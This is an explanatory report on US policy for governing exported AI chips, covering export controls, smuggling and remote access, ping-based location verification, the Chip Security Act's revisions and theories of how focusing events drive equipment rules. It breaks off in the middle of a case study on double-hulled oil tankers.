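# How Events Shift Political Support for AI Chip Governance Requirements

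## What are AI chip governance requirements, and who decides on them?

An AI chip governance requirement is a legal duty to equip AI chips with a feature, or follow a procedure, that lets a government check or limit where the chips are or how they are used. An AI chip is a processor, usually from the US companies Nvidia or AMD, that data centres use to train and run large AI models. The United States already requires a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, but as of early December 2026 no US law requires chips sold abroad to include a way to check where they end up. Members of Congress proposed such a law in May 2025 and have argued over it since. During that time there have been Chinese model releases, smuggling prosecutions and, in November 2026, a scandal at Nvidia.

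### The chips and their makers

Training a large model requires an enormous number of multiplications, most of which can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for video games, does thousands of them in parallel, and most AI chips are GPUs adapted for data centres. Developers link thousands of chips to train a leading model, so the speed at which chips pass data to one another matters almost as much as the speed of each chip, as does the fast memory beside the processor. US export rules have at various times limited all three.

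Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and switching to another supplier is expensive because AI developers have spent more than a decade writing software for Nvidia's products. Nvidia owns no chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all the high-bandwidth memory. A newcomer would have to match decades of work at each of these stages. This concentration makes regulation easier, because a rule that binds Nvidia and AMD covers most of the world's supply.

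### Export controls since October 2022

Export controls are US rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS sets a performance threshold, and any chip above it needs a licence to be sent to a restricted country. BIS may judge applications case by case or announce in advance that it will normally refuse them. It also keeps an Entity List of named buyers who need licences for goods that others can buy freely. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, so BIS can regulate a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia.

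The first general limits on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, covered chips that combined high computing speed with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but cut the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by measuring total processing performance and performance density (computing power relative to the chip's size). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fewer cores but very fast memory, making it suitable for running trained models.

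The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. (A Congressional Research Service report dates the block to May in its table of chips, but also cites an Nvidia securities filing from April.) In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200. BIS wrote the new licensing policy into a rule in January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, stayed off limits to China.

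| Nvidia chip | What it is | Rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data-centre chip of 2020 | 2022: October rule requires a licence |
| H100 | Its successor | 2022: same rule |
| H800 | H100 with a slower link, made for China | 2023: October rule requires a licence |
| H20 | Cut-down H100, made for China | 2025: licence required from April; sales allowed again from July |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | 2026: January rule allows licences case by case |
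| Blackwell | Generation after the H200 | Needs a licence under the 2023 limits; the 2026 easing leaves it out |

In February 2026, two months after the president announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that the company had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

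All of these rules apply at the moment of sale. Once a chip is abroad, BIS depends on paperwork, tips and occasional visits. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, and that exporters must look out for "red flags" but are responsible for a chip's final use only to the extent that they knew of it. A seller who does not know where its chips went therefore faces fairly little legal risk. Chip governance requirements would change that by providing information about where chips go.

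### Smuggling, legal sales and remote access

Chinese companies can get access to restricted chips in several ways. These differ legally, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another, but the debate often groups them together. Opening a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" in a single sentence (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

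Diversion is the movement of a chip from its approved buyer or place to a forbidden one. Smuggling is diversion by deliberate and illegal means, such as false papers or front companies. In a typical scheme, a trading company in a third country orders servers for its own supposed data centre and sends them on to China. A reliable location check would expose this crime because the chips are not where they were approved to be.

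A Chinese company can also gain the use of chips through a legal sale. The buyer might be the company's subsidiary abroad or a cloud company with no Chinese owner, often a neocloud, meaning a newer firm that mainly rents out AI chips. Since October 2023, BIS has required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. An independent cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore could generally buy chips without a licence until November 2026, when BIS added those two countries, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to the list of destinations that require one. A location check would find nothing wrong with a chip in such a company's data centre, because the chip is where its seller said it would be.

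Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, so no chip crosses a border. An engineer in Beijing can train a model on a rented cluster in Johor much as one in California could. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted this as part of a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had no clear replacement for the next eighteen months.

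BIS issued an interim final rule on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.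 Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so the legality of some of the cases that Congress has been arguing about is in dispute.

### The range of possible requirements

The mildest requirement is an audit, in which an inspector visits the data centre and counts the chips, or the owner counts them and certifies the result. This requires no change to the hardware. The Chip Security Act, the main live proposal, would allow audits. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose from, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the sound practical objection that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move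 chips before they arrive, so visits would have to be random or at very short notice.

Location verification means checking that a chip is in the location its export approval specifies, for example by timing the chip's replies to signals from a server at a known place. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it in *Tracking AI Chips* as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. It is also one of the options in the Chip Security Act, so the bill could become law and lead only to inspections.

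Usage reporting would show a government how heavily chips run, for which customers, and perhaps on what kind of job. It is the mildest measure that could bear directly on remote access. The closest existing example is a commercial tool, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and said on 30 November 2026 that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt it. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This condition of sale is weaker than a statute because Nvidia can drop it.

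Limits on how chips are used can be legal or technical. The November 2026 rule is a legal limit. It restricts whom a data centre may serve, but the chips would run just as well for a forbidden customer. A technical limit would be built into the chip, which might be unable to join a cluster above a certain size, or might stop after a set amount of work until it received a new digital licence. The H800's slower link was a crude technical limit, although Nvidia designed it to stay under a threshold and nobody could adjust it afterwards.

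The most drastic measure is remote disabling, which would let the manufacturer or a government switch off a diverted chip. It is the only measure here that would disable the chip as well as reveal the problem. It also carries the greatest risk, since an attacker who gained control of the switch could shut down lawful data centres, and foreign buyers would have reason to avoid hardware that the US government could turn off. China's internet regulator voiced security concerns about the H20 chip in July 2025, which suggests that such a feature would be poorly received there.

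Technical limits on use and remote disabling exist only as proposals. Neither appears in Faisal's summary of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put into the 2026 defence bill. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act is a chip governance requirement in the sense used here, and it covers audits and location. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines.

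### Who decides

Congress can write a requirement into law, and only a law would bind later administrations. The Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees matter most because they have jurisdiction over export controls. But statutes on chip controls tend to leave the hard choices to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would choose the mechanism and decide what is feasible, so the same text could lead to very different requirements depending on how committed the bureau is.

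BIS answers to the White House, which has clearly made the final decisions over the past two years. The president announced the H200 decision before BIS wrote the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. The White House has also attached revenue and trade conditions to chip sales. In August 2025, BIS approved the H20 on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. A presidential proclamation accompanying the H200 decision put a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to a customer abroad. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, which may be why the later charge applies to imports.

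Congress and the administration do not always agree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes mixed signals in January 2026, when the administration reopened H200 sales while interest grew in Congress in restricting remote access to such chips.

Chipmakers have no vote on the requirements, but lawmakers mostly have to rely on them to learn what chips can do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's people had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays the remark from *MIT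 Technology Review*. The claim rests on Foster's memory of a conversation, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Still, the launch of Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable than the association's, at least for roughly checking which country a chip is in.

### Why the defence bill matters

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets policy and authorises spending for the US military. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, while most separate bills never become law. A separate chip bill needs floor time in both chambers and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and a president who dislikes it can veto it with little political risk. If the same text is put in the NDAA, it needs only the agreement of the leaders and committee chairs who negotiate the final package. Other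 members then vote on the whole package, and a president who objects to one part has to veto the entire defense bill to stop it.

Legislators have long used the National Defense Authorization Act to pass measures that have much less to do with defence than chip bills do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has whole divisions on water projects and forests. The previous year's act included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

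The "must-pass" label applies to the final defence bill, not to every step before it. The House approved its own version in July 2026 by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Because a few people settle the final text in private, any one of them can hold up a measure that most members would support. Scott's approval was the last one the three chip bills needed, Faisal reports, and he first signalled it on 3 December, the day of his hearing with Nvidia's chief executive. A year earlier, by contrast, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve US buyers before Chinese ones.

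## How would location checks work, and what does the Chip Security Act ask for?

Most proposals for location verification rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the computer that sent the message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, judged such "delay-based schemes" the most promising way to tell regulators where exported chips are. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists two other approaches, satellite positioning and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. But satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and receiving them would require new hardware. Geofencing needs a separate way to find the chip's location.

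### Timing a chip's reply

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number, with a digital signature to show that the request is genuine. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and that no other chip holds, then sends it back. The landmark checks the signature against a matching public key to confirm which chip replied. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. The landmark then converts the time between sending the number and receiving the reply into a maximum distance to the chip.

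Nvidia's recent chips already have the main feature location checks need. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, points out in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs can "cryptographically attest to their identity", and engineers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100.

The arithmetic is simple. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through the glass of a fibre-optic cable. The message has to go out and come back, so

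maximum distance = speed × reply time ÷ 2.

Suppose an exporter has approval to send a chip to Singapore, and a landmark there gets the chip's answer after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,500 km of the landmark, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, and within about 1,000 km if it went by fibre. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 by fibre, and longer in practice because cables do not run straight. The chip is therefore not in Hong Kong, or in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta.

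A slow reply is much weaker evidence. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hong Kong or from one in Singapore on a congested network. The operator of the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. Using more landmarks also helps, because each reply limits the chip's location to a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research that found fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy around the world.

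### Accuracy and limits

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, says the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the news site Tech Times. *The Chip Security Act*, a brief supporting the bill from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles when a chip exchanges signals with a dozen or more landmarks. The two figures are compatible because CSET describes the best case and the foundation the typical one. Small timing errors matter at this scale, since a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay in fibre shifts the estimate by about 32 km.

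The foundation considers 60 miles precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is fair for checking whether a chip approved for Singapore or the Gulf has ended up in China, but too generous where borders are close. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from Johor, a Malaysian state with many new data centres, and a timing check could easily place a chip on the wrong side. It also cannot reliably distinguish between nearby data centres, so it cannot confirm which company in a city has the chips.

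Timing checks are useless in data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security, because the chips there cannot respond. Chips also stop responding when they break or lose power, so a missing response alone does not prove smuggling. If a whole shipment stopped responding at once, though, inspectors would have a good reason to visit.

The method also depends on keeping the key secret from smugglers who physically have the chips. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, treat this as a weakness and propose identifying each chip by physical traits of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. For now, location checks are best understood as a way to make smuggling more expensive and easier to notice, though a well-funded state might still get around them.

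No improvement in accuracy would reveal who is using a chip, so the method cannot detect remote access.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, followed a week later with the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which had seven cosponsors, four of them Democrats. Under the main provision, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one. The requirement applies to chips bound for allies such as Britain and Japan as well as those bound for Malaysia.

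The bill identifies covered chips by their codes on the US export control list. The main codes are 3A090, for chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090, for computers that contain them, so the bill's reach changes whenever BIS changes those thresholds. The codes can also cover very fast chips made for other purposes, and Huizenga narrowed the definition when he offered the text as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026. That amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches.

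The original bill defined a chip security mechanism very loosely, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, but the measure had to verify location. Later versions list what counts. The June amendment gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, in which a company certifies that all of its chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" checks, meaning the timing method, with a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
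- any other mechanism, or combination, that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The second option is open only to a company that has its headquarters in the United States, is a subsidiary of one that does, or satisfies Commerce that it is reliable. The US company is also expected to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft or Amazon could probably meet those terms in data centres they run abroad. A Malaysian neocloud that buys servers through a dealer would find it harder. The conditions seem sensible, because such buyers pose the greatest risk of diversion.

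Commerce chooses among the options after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the June amendment it may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could require pings in Southeast Asia and accept a yearly count in Germany. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and a supporter of the bill, points out that audits suit data centres that are off the internet. But an audit only shows where chips are on the day it is done, while a landmark could be used to check a chip's location every hour.

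Most of the work would fall on companies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add about $12 million to federal spending from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. That would pay for few government inspectors relative to the number of data centres worldwide. The estimate excludes costs to chipmakers and their customers.

The bill also requires reporting. In the May 2025 version, anyone with an export licence or other authorisation had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The bill would let Commerce record the location and current user of every exported chip, and require sellers to provide the details it needs. It does not require Commerce to keep such a record, though Rehman argues that it should.

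Finally, Commerce has to study further features. The May 2025 bill required it to examine "workload verification methods", which would check what kind of job a chip is running, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The second phrase is broad enough to include remote disabling. The original bill could therefore have led from location checks to much stronger controls without another vote in Congress.

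### How the text changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42 to 0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The clauses Rehman quotes from the revised version differ from the original in several ways.

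| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Allow "reliable verification" of illegal diversion to "destinations of concern", as far as practicable |
| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
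| Deadline for the study of further features | One year | Two years |
| Features that Commerce finds appropriate | It "shall" require them within two years of the study | It "may" require them within two years of the study |

The longer deadlines are the most visible change. If the act became law in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require an audit, and until about the end of 2030 to require anything stronger. Under the original timetable, the later deadline would have been a year earlier. Commerce could move faster than either timetable requires.

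The change from "shall" to "may" probably matters more than the dates. The May 2025 bill obliged Commerce to require any feature it found appropriate, while the committee's version lets Commerce decide not to require a feature even after finding it appropriate.

The purpose of the check also became narrower. The original bill called for location verification of every chip. The committee's version requires only a check on whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines these destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, plus any that Commerce adds. Moving a chip from an approved data centre in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Thailand would breach the terms of its paperwork, but the mechanism would not have to detect the move. This is a loss, because smugglers often send goods through several countries, but the narrower purpose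 also makes the timing method's modest accuracy much less of a problem.

The committee made the bill stricter in one respect. Under the May 2025 wording, a company did not have to report anything if it had received no information about a problem. The March 2026 wording would also require it to report a failed check, once it has had reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. The government would therefore learn about a chip that stopped responding even if nobody knew why.

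Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but the change came long before the association's public attack in March 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up substitute text dated 15 July 2025, already changes the deadline from 180 days to one year, so the sponsors had dropped the 180-day deadline within about ten weeks. The draft also replaces "outfitted with" with "secured by", which suggests that a chip would no longer have to carry the mechanism itself, but it still calls for location verification. An amendment for the previous year's defence bill, which went to the House Rules Committee (2025) at the end of August, also has the one-year deadline.

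Huizenga's June 2026 amendment loosens the text further. The final rule "may" include a duty to report failed checks, which the committee's version had made compulsory. Commerce would first have to carry out an assessment, report to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. The requirement itself would apply only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which must be technically feasible and cost-effective and must protect US technological leadership. Commerce could also waive any part of the act if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, so an administration that disliked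 the act would find it easier to recommend weak mechanisms in the first place.

The amendment also drops workload verification and modified functionality from the list of things to study. Under a new clause, nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund cites the first part of this clause to answer fears of back doors, and claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That claim is too strong, because the clause only means that the act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not prohibit one, and the amendment leaves Commerce's other powers under export law intact.

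### Can companies meet the requirements?

When the bill's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the original cosponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

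The outside evidence mostly supports Foster. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he expects Nvidia would need only a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do," he said. Nvidia has acknowledged that a system for sending "limited telemetry", including location, would be technically feasible. That admission is narrower than the one Foster describes, because a system that reports a location is easier to build than one that resists a determined smuggler.

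Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a small demonstration and a worldwide system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification is unreliable and would be ineffective at scale. A successful demonstration on a few H100s does not refute that. Nobody has yet shown a working worldwide system, which would have to check the locations of millions of chips in many countries, distinguish faults from thefts, and resist attacks by people with both money and physical access to the hardware.

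But the act does not demand one. It requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and the later versions accept an audit. Counting chips in a building seems feasible for an industry that already keeps inventories. The association's objection therefore applies only to pings, and only if Commerce chooses them. The same phrase also has a drawback for supporters, because it ties the first requirement to the techniques available on that day. A sturdier method that arrived six months later, such as the hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose, might have to wait for the second round of studies.

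If the act passes, the argument over feasibility will move to the Commerce Department, which will need technical advice from the companies it is about to regulate. Whether or not it does, Foster wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and check that licence before a chip could connect.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest product in commercial use to a location check. It collects operating data such as power draw, load, temperature and errors, and shows it by data-centre location, which can indicate the country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters, according to Newsroom America, but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

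The software identifies each chip through attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own key. Voltgrid News, again drawing on Tech Times, notes that Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell chips and the next generation, Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the generation before Blackwell, so Fleet Intelligence could not verify the identity of a large stock of powerful chips already abroad. The H100 demonstrations suggest that this limitation comes from Nvidia's product more than from the older chips themselves.

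Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company has not published a total, but it sells millions of these chips, so the share must be small. Nvidia now plans to make the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, but it has not disclosed what would happen to one that refused, or whether BIS would receive the data outside audits.

Fleet Intelligence could probably qualify under the Chip Security Act, either as a ping-based check or under the option for other methods, if Commerce were satisfied that customers could not falsify the results. Its load data would also show that a cluster was busy, but not whether the remote customer was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

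## When do sudden events lead to new equipment rules?

The Chip Security Act has been before Congress since May 2025, but legislators often leave workable proposals alone for years until an accident or scandal makes them urgent. Political scientists have tried to explain why a few events have this effect and most do not, drawing mainly on American health, transport and energy policy. Earlier rules for oil tankers, trains and aircraft offer a way to test their theories.

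### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people in government come to believe that a condition needs action, because the statistics get worse or something goes wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

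A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide and a law can pass. Someone has to bring the three together, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They usually attach an existing proposal to whatever problem has just appeared. An event that occurs when no proposal is ready should therefore lead to little legislation. Evidence that Congress often designs lasting rules from scratch in the weeks after a disaster would count against Kingdon's theory.

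Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. This makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can explain any failure by saying that the politics were not right. The theory is more useful for working out in advance which conditions for change are missing.

### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely to cover disasters, a policymaker's personal experience, and symbols such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, uses the term only for sudden events that happen at a definite time and place. By his definition, a potential focusing event is rare, causes harm or suggests that harm may come, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public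 at the same time. An oil spill fits this definition, but an alarming product launch by a foreign company probably does not, though it could become a symbol in Kingdon's sense.

Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear, which is why the term is "potential focusing event." He generally looks for those effects over the two years after the event.

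Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did, they talked about spills in general. The nuclear industry was much more willing to testify about the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. By all accounts the accident had killed nobody, and it left no visible damage, so the industry could present it as proof that its backup safety systems worked. Visible harm matters partly because it makes that defence harder.

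Birkland originally thought that an event narrows debate by bringing the real causes of a problem into focus, but he now thinks it often widens debate. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got weapons past airport screening and entered unlocked cockpits, and Congress addressed both weaknesses. But the attacks also revived a wide range of older ideas about aviation security, and conservatives had wanted many provisions of the Patriot Act for years. Congress passed that act long before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004.

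Birkland concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but cannot create a policy by itself. A lasting rule in a field where nobody had been pushing for one would be evidence against his conclusion. Two events close together have more effect than one, because people start to see a trend. Both sides know that attention fades, so supporters of change hurry while opponents delay, hoping that the debate will move from the damage to the cost of preventing it.

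### Who gets the blame

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that an event matters through the story people tell about its cause. That story determines who should pay and which remedy seems natural, so rival groups compete to tell it. She distinguished four kinds, which a textbook chapter from the Maricopa Community Colleges, *Developing Causal Stories*, also sets out:

- in an accidental story, the harm comes from fate or nature, and nobody is to blame;
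- in an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused it;
- in a mechanical story, somebody caused it through machines, or through people who were only carrying out orders;
- in an inadvertent story, people acted deliberately but did not foresee the harm, or were careless about it.

If a restricted chip turns up in Beijing, a prosecutor can blame a smuggler who lied, which suggests prison, while a legislator can blame a manufacturer that never checked where its products went, which suggests a new duty for manufacturers. Both explanations can be true. If Stone is right, the remedy should depend on which one prevails. She would be wrong if remedies depended only on the amount of damage.

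Even the most persuasive explanation of an event does not always lead to new rules. After the school shootings of the late 1990s, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded schools. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that Congress passed harsher penalties and funded school security, both of which it had the power to do.

### Long stability and sudden change

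Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. A small group of officials, committee members and companies usually runs a specialised field, helped by the field's favourable public image. Many such groups work in parallel, but congressional leaders can attend to only a few issues at once. When an issue reaches those leaders, the attention it gets is usually negative, and the group can quickly lose control. If they are right, policy should change very little in most years and a great deal in a few. Steady adjustment in proportion to the problem would be evidence against the theory.

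Baumgartner and Jones's history of nuclear power also gives a reason not to overstate an event's effect. They found that the group controlling US nuclear policy had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people think ended the industry's growth.

### Three events that led to equipment rules

| | Oil tankers | Trains | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | *Exxon Valdez* spill, 24 March 1989 | Chatsworth collision, 12 September 2008 | Loss of flight MH370, 8 March 2014 |
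| Earlier proposal | Double-bottom bill, 1975 | Safety board recommendation, 1970 | French investigators' recommendation, 2009 |
| Time from event to rule | 17 months | 34 days | 20 months for routine tracking |
| Original deadline | Phase-out from 1995 to 2015 | End of 2015 | November 2018 for routine tracking, January 2021 for distress signals |
| Compliance | Last exemptions ended in January 2015 | December 2020 | Routine tracking from November 2018, distress signals from January 2025 |

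### Double hulls for oil tankers

A double-hulled tanker has a second skin around its cargo, so a collision or grounding may pierce the outer one without releasing oil. A double bottom protects the cargo only from below. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington State introduced a bill to require double bottoms in January 1975. Two years later, after a series of tanker accidents, Carter (1977) ordered new rules in his *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress*. The rules would require double bottoms on all new tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons calling at US ports, including foreign ones.

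The idea failed at an international conference in 1978. Only France, which had suffered the huge *Amoco Cadiz* spill that year, supported the United States, according to The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989). Congress was reluctant to impose a cost on US ships that their foreign competitors would not face, so it settled for a rule on where ballast tanks are placed. These tanks protect at most 45% of a tanker's hull.

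The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of oil, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. That August, the Senate still rejected a double-hull amendment by 51 votes to 48. It instead passed a weaker measure that gave the Coast Guard a year to study double bottoms and told it to require them unless it could prove they were unnecessary.

Over the following year, more tankers had accidents while negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the final bill, and the Bush administration endorsed a double-hull plan, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* reported at the time. The oil and shipping industries asked Congress to wait for a scientific study, the delaying tactic that Birkland describes, but they were no longer united. Conoco, a large oil company, ordered two double-hulled tankers, according to the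 Los Angeles Times' *Conoco Says It Will Order Oil Tankers With Double Hulls*. The Oil Pollution Act became law on 18 August 1990, and the U.S. Coast Guard then had to enforce the law's timetable for retiring single-hulled ships.

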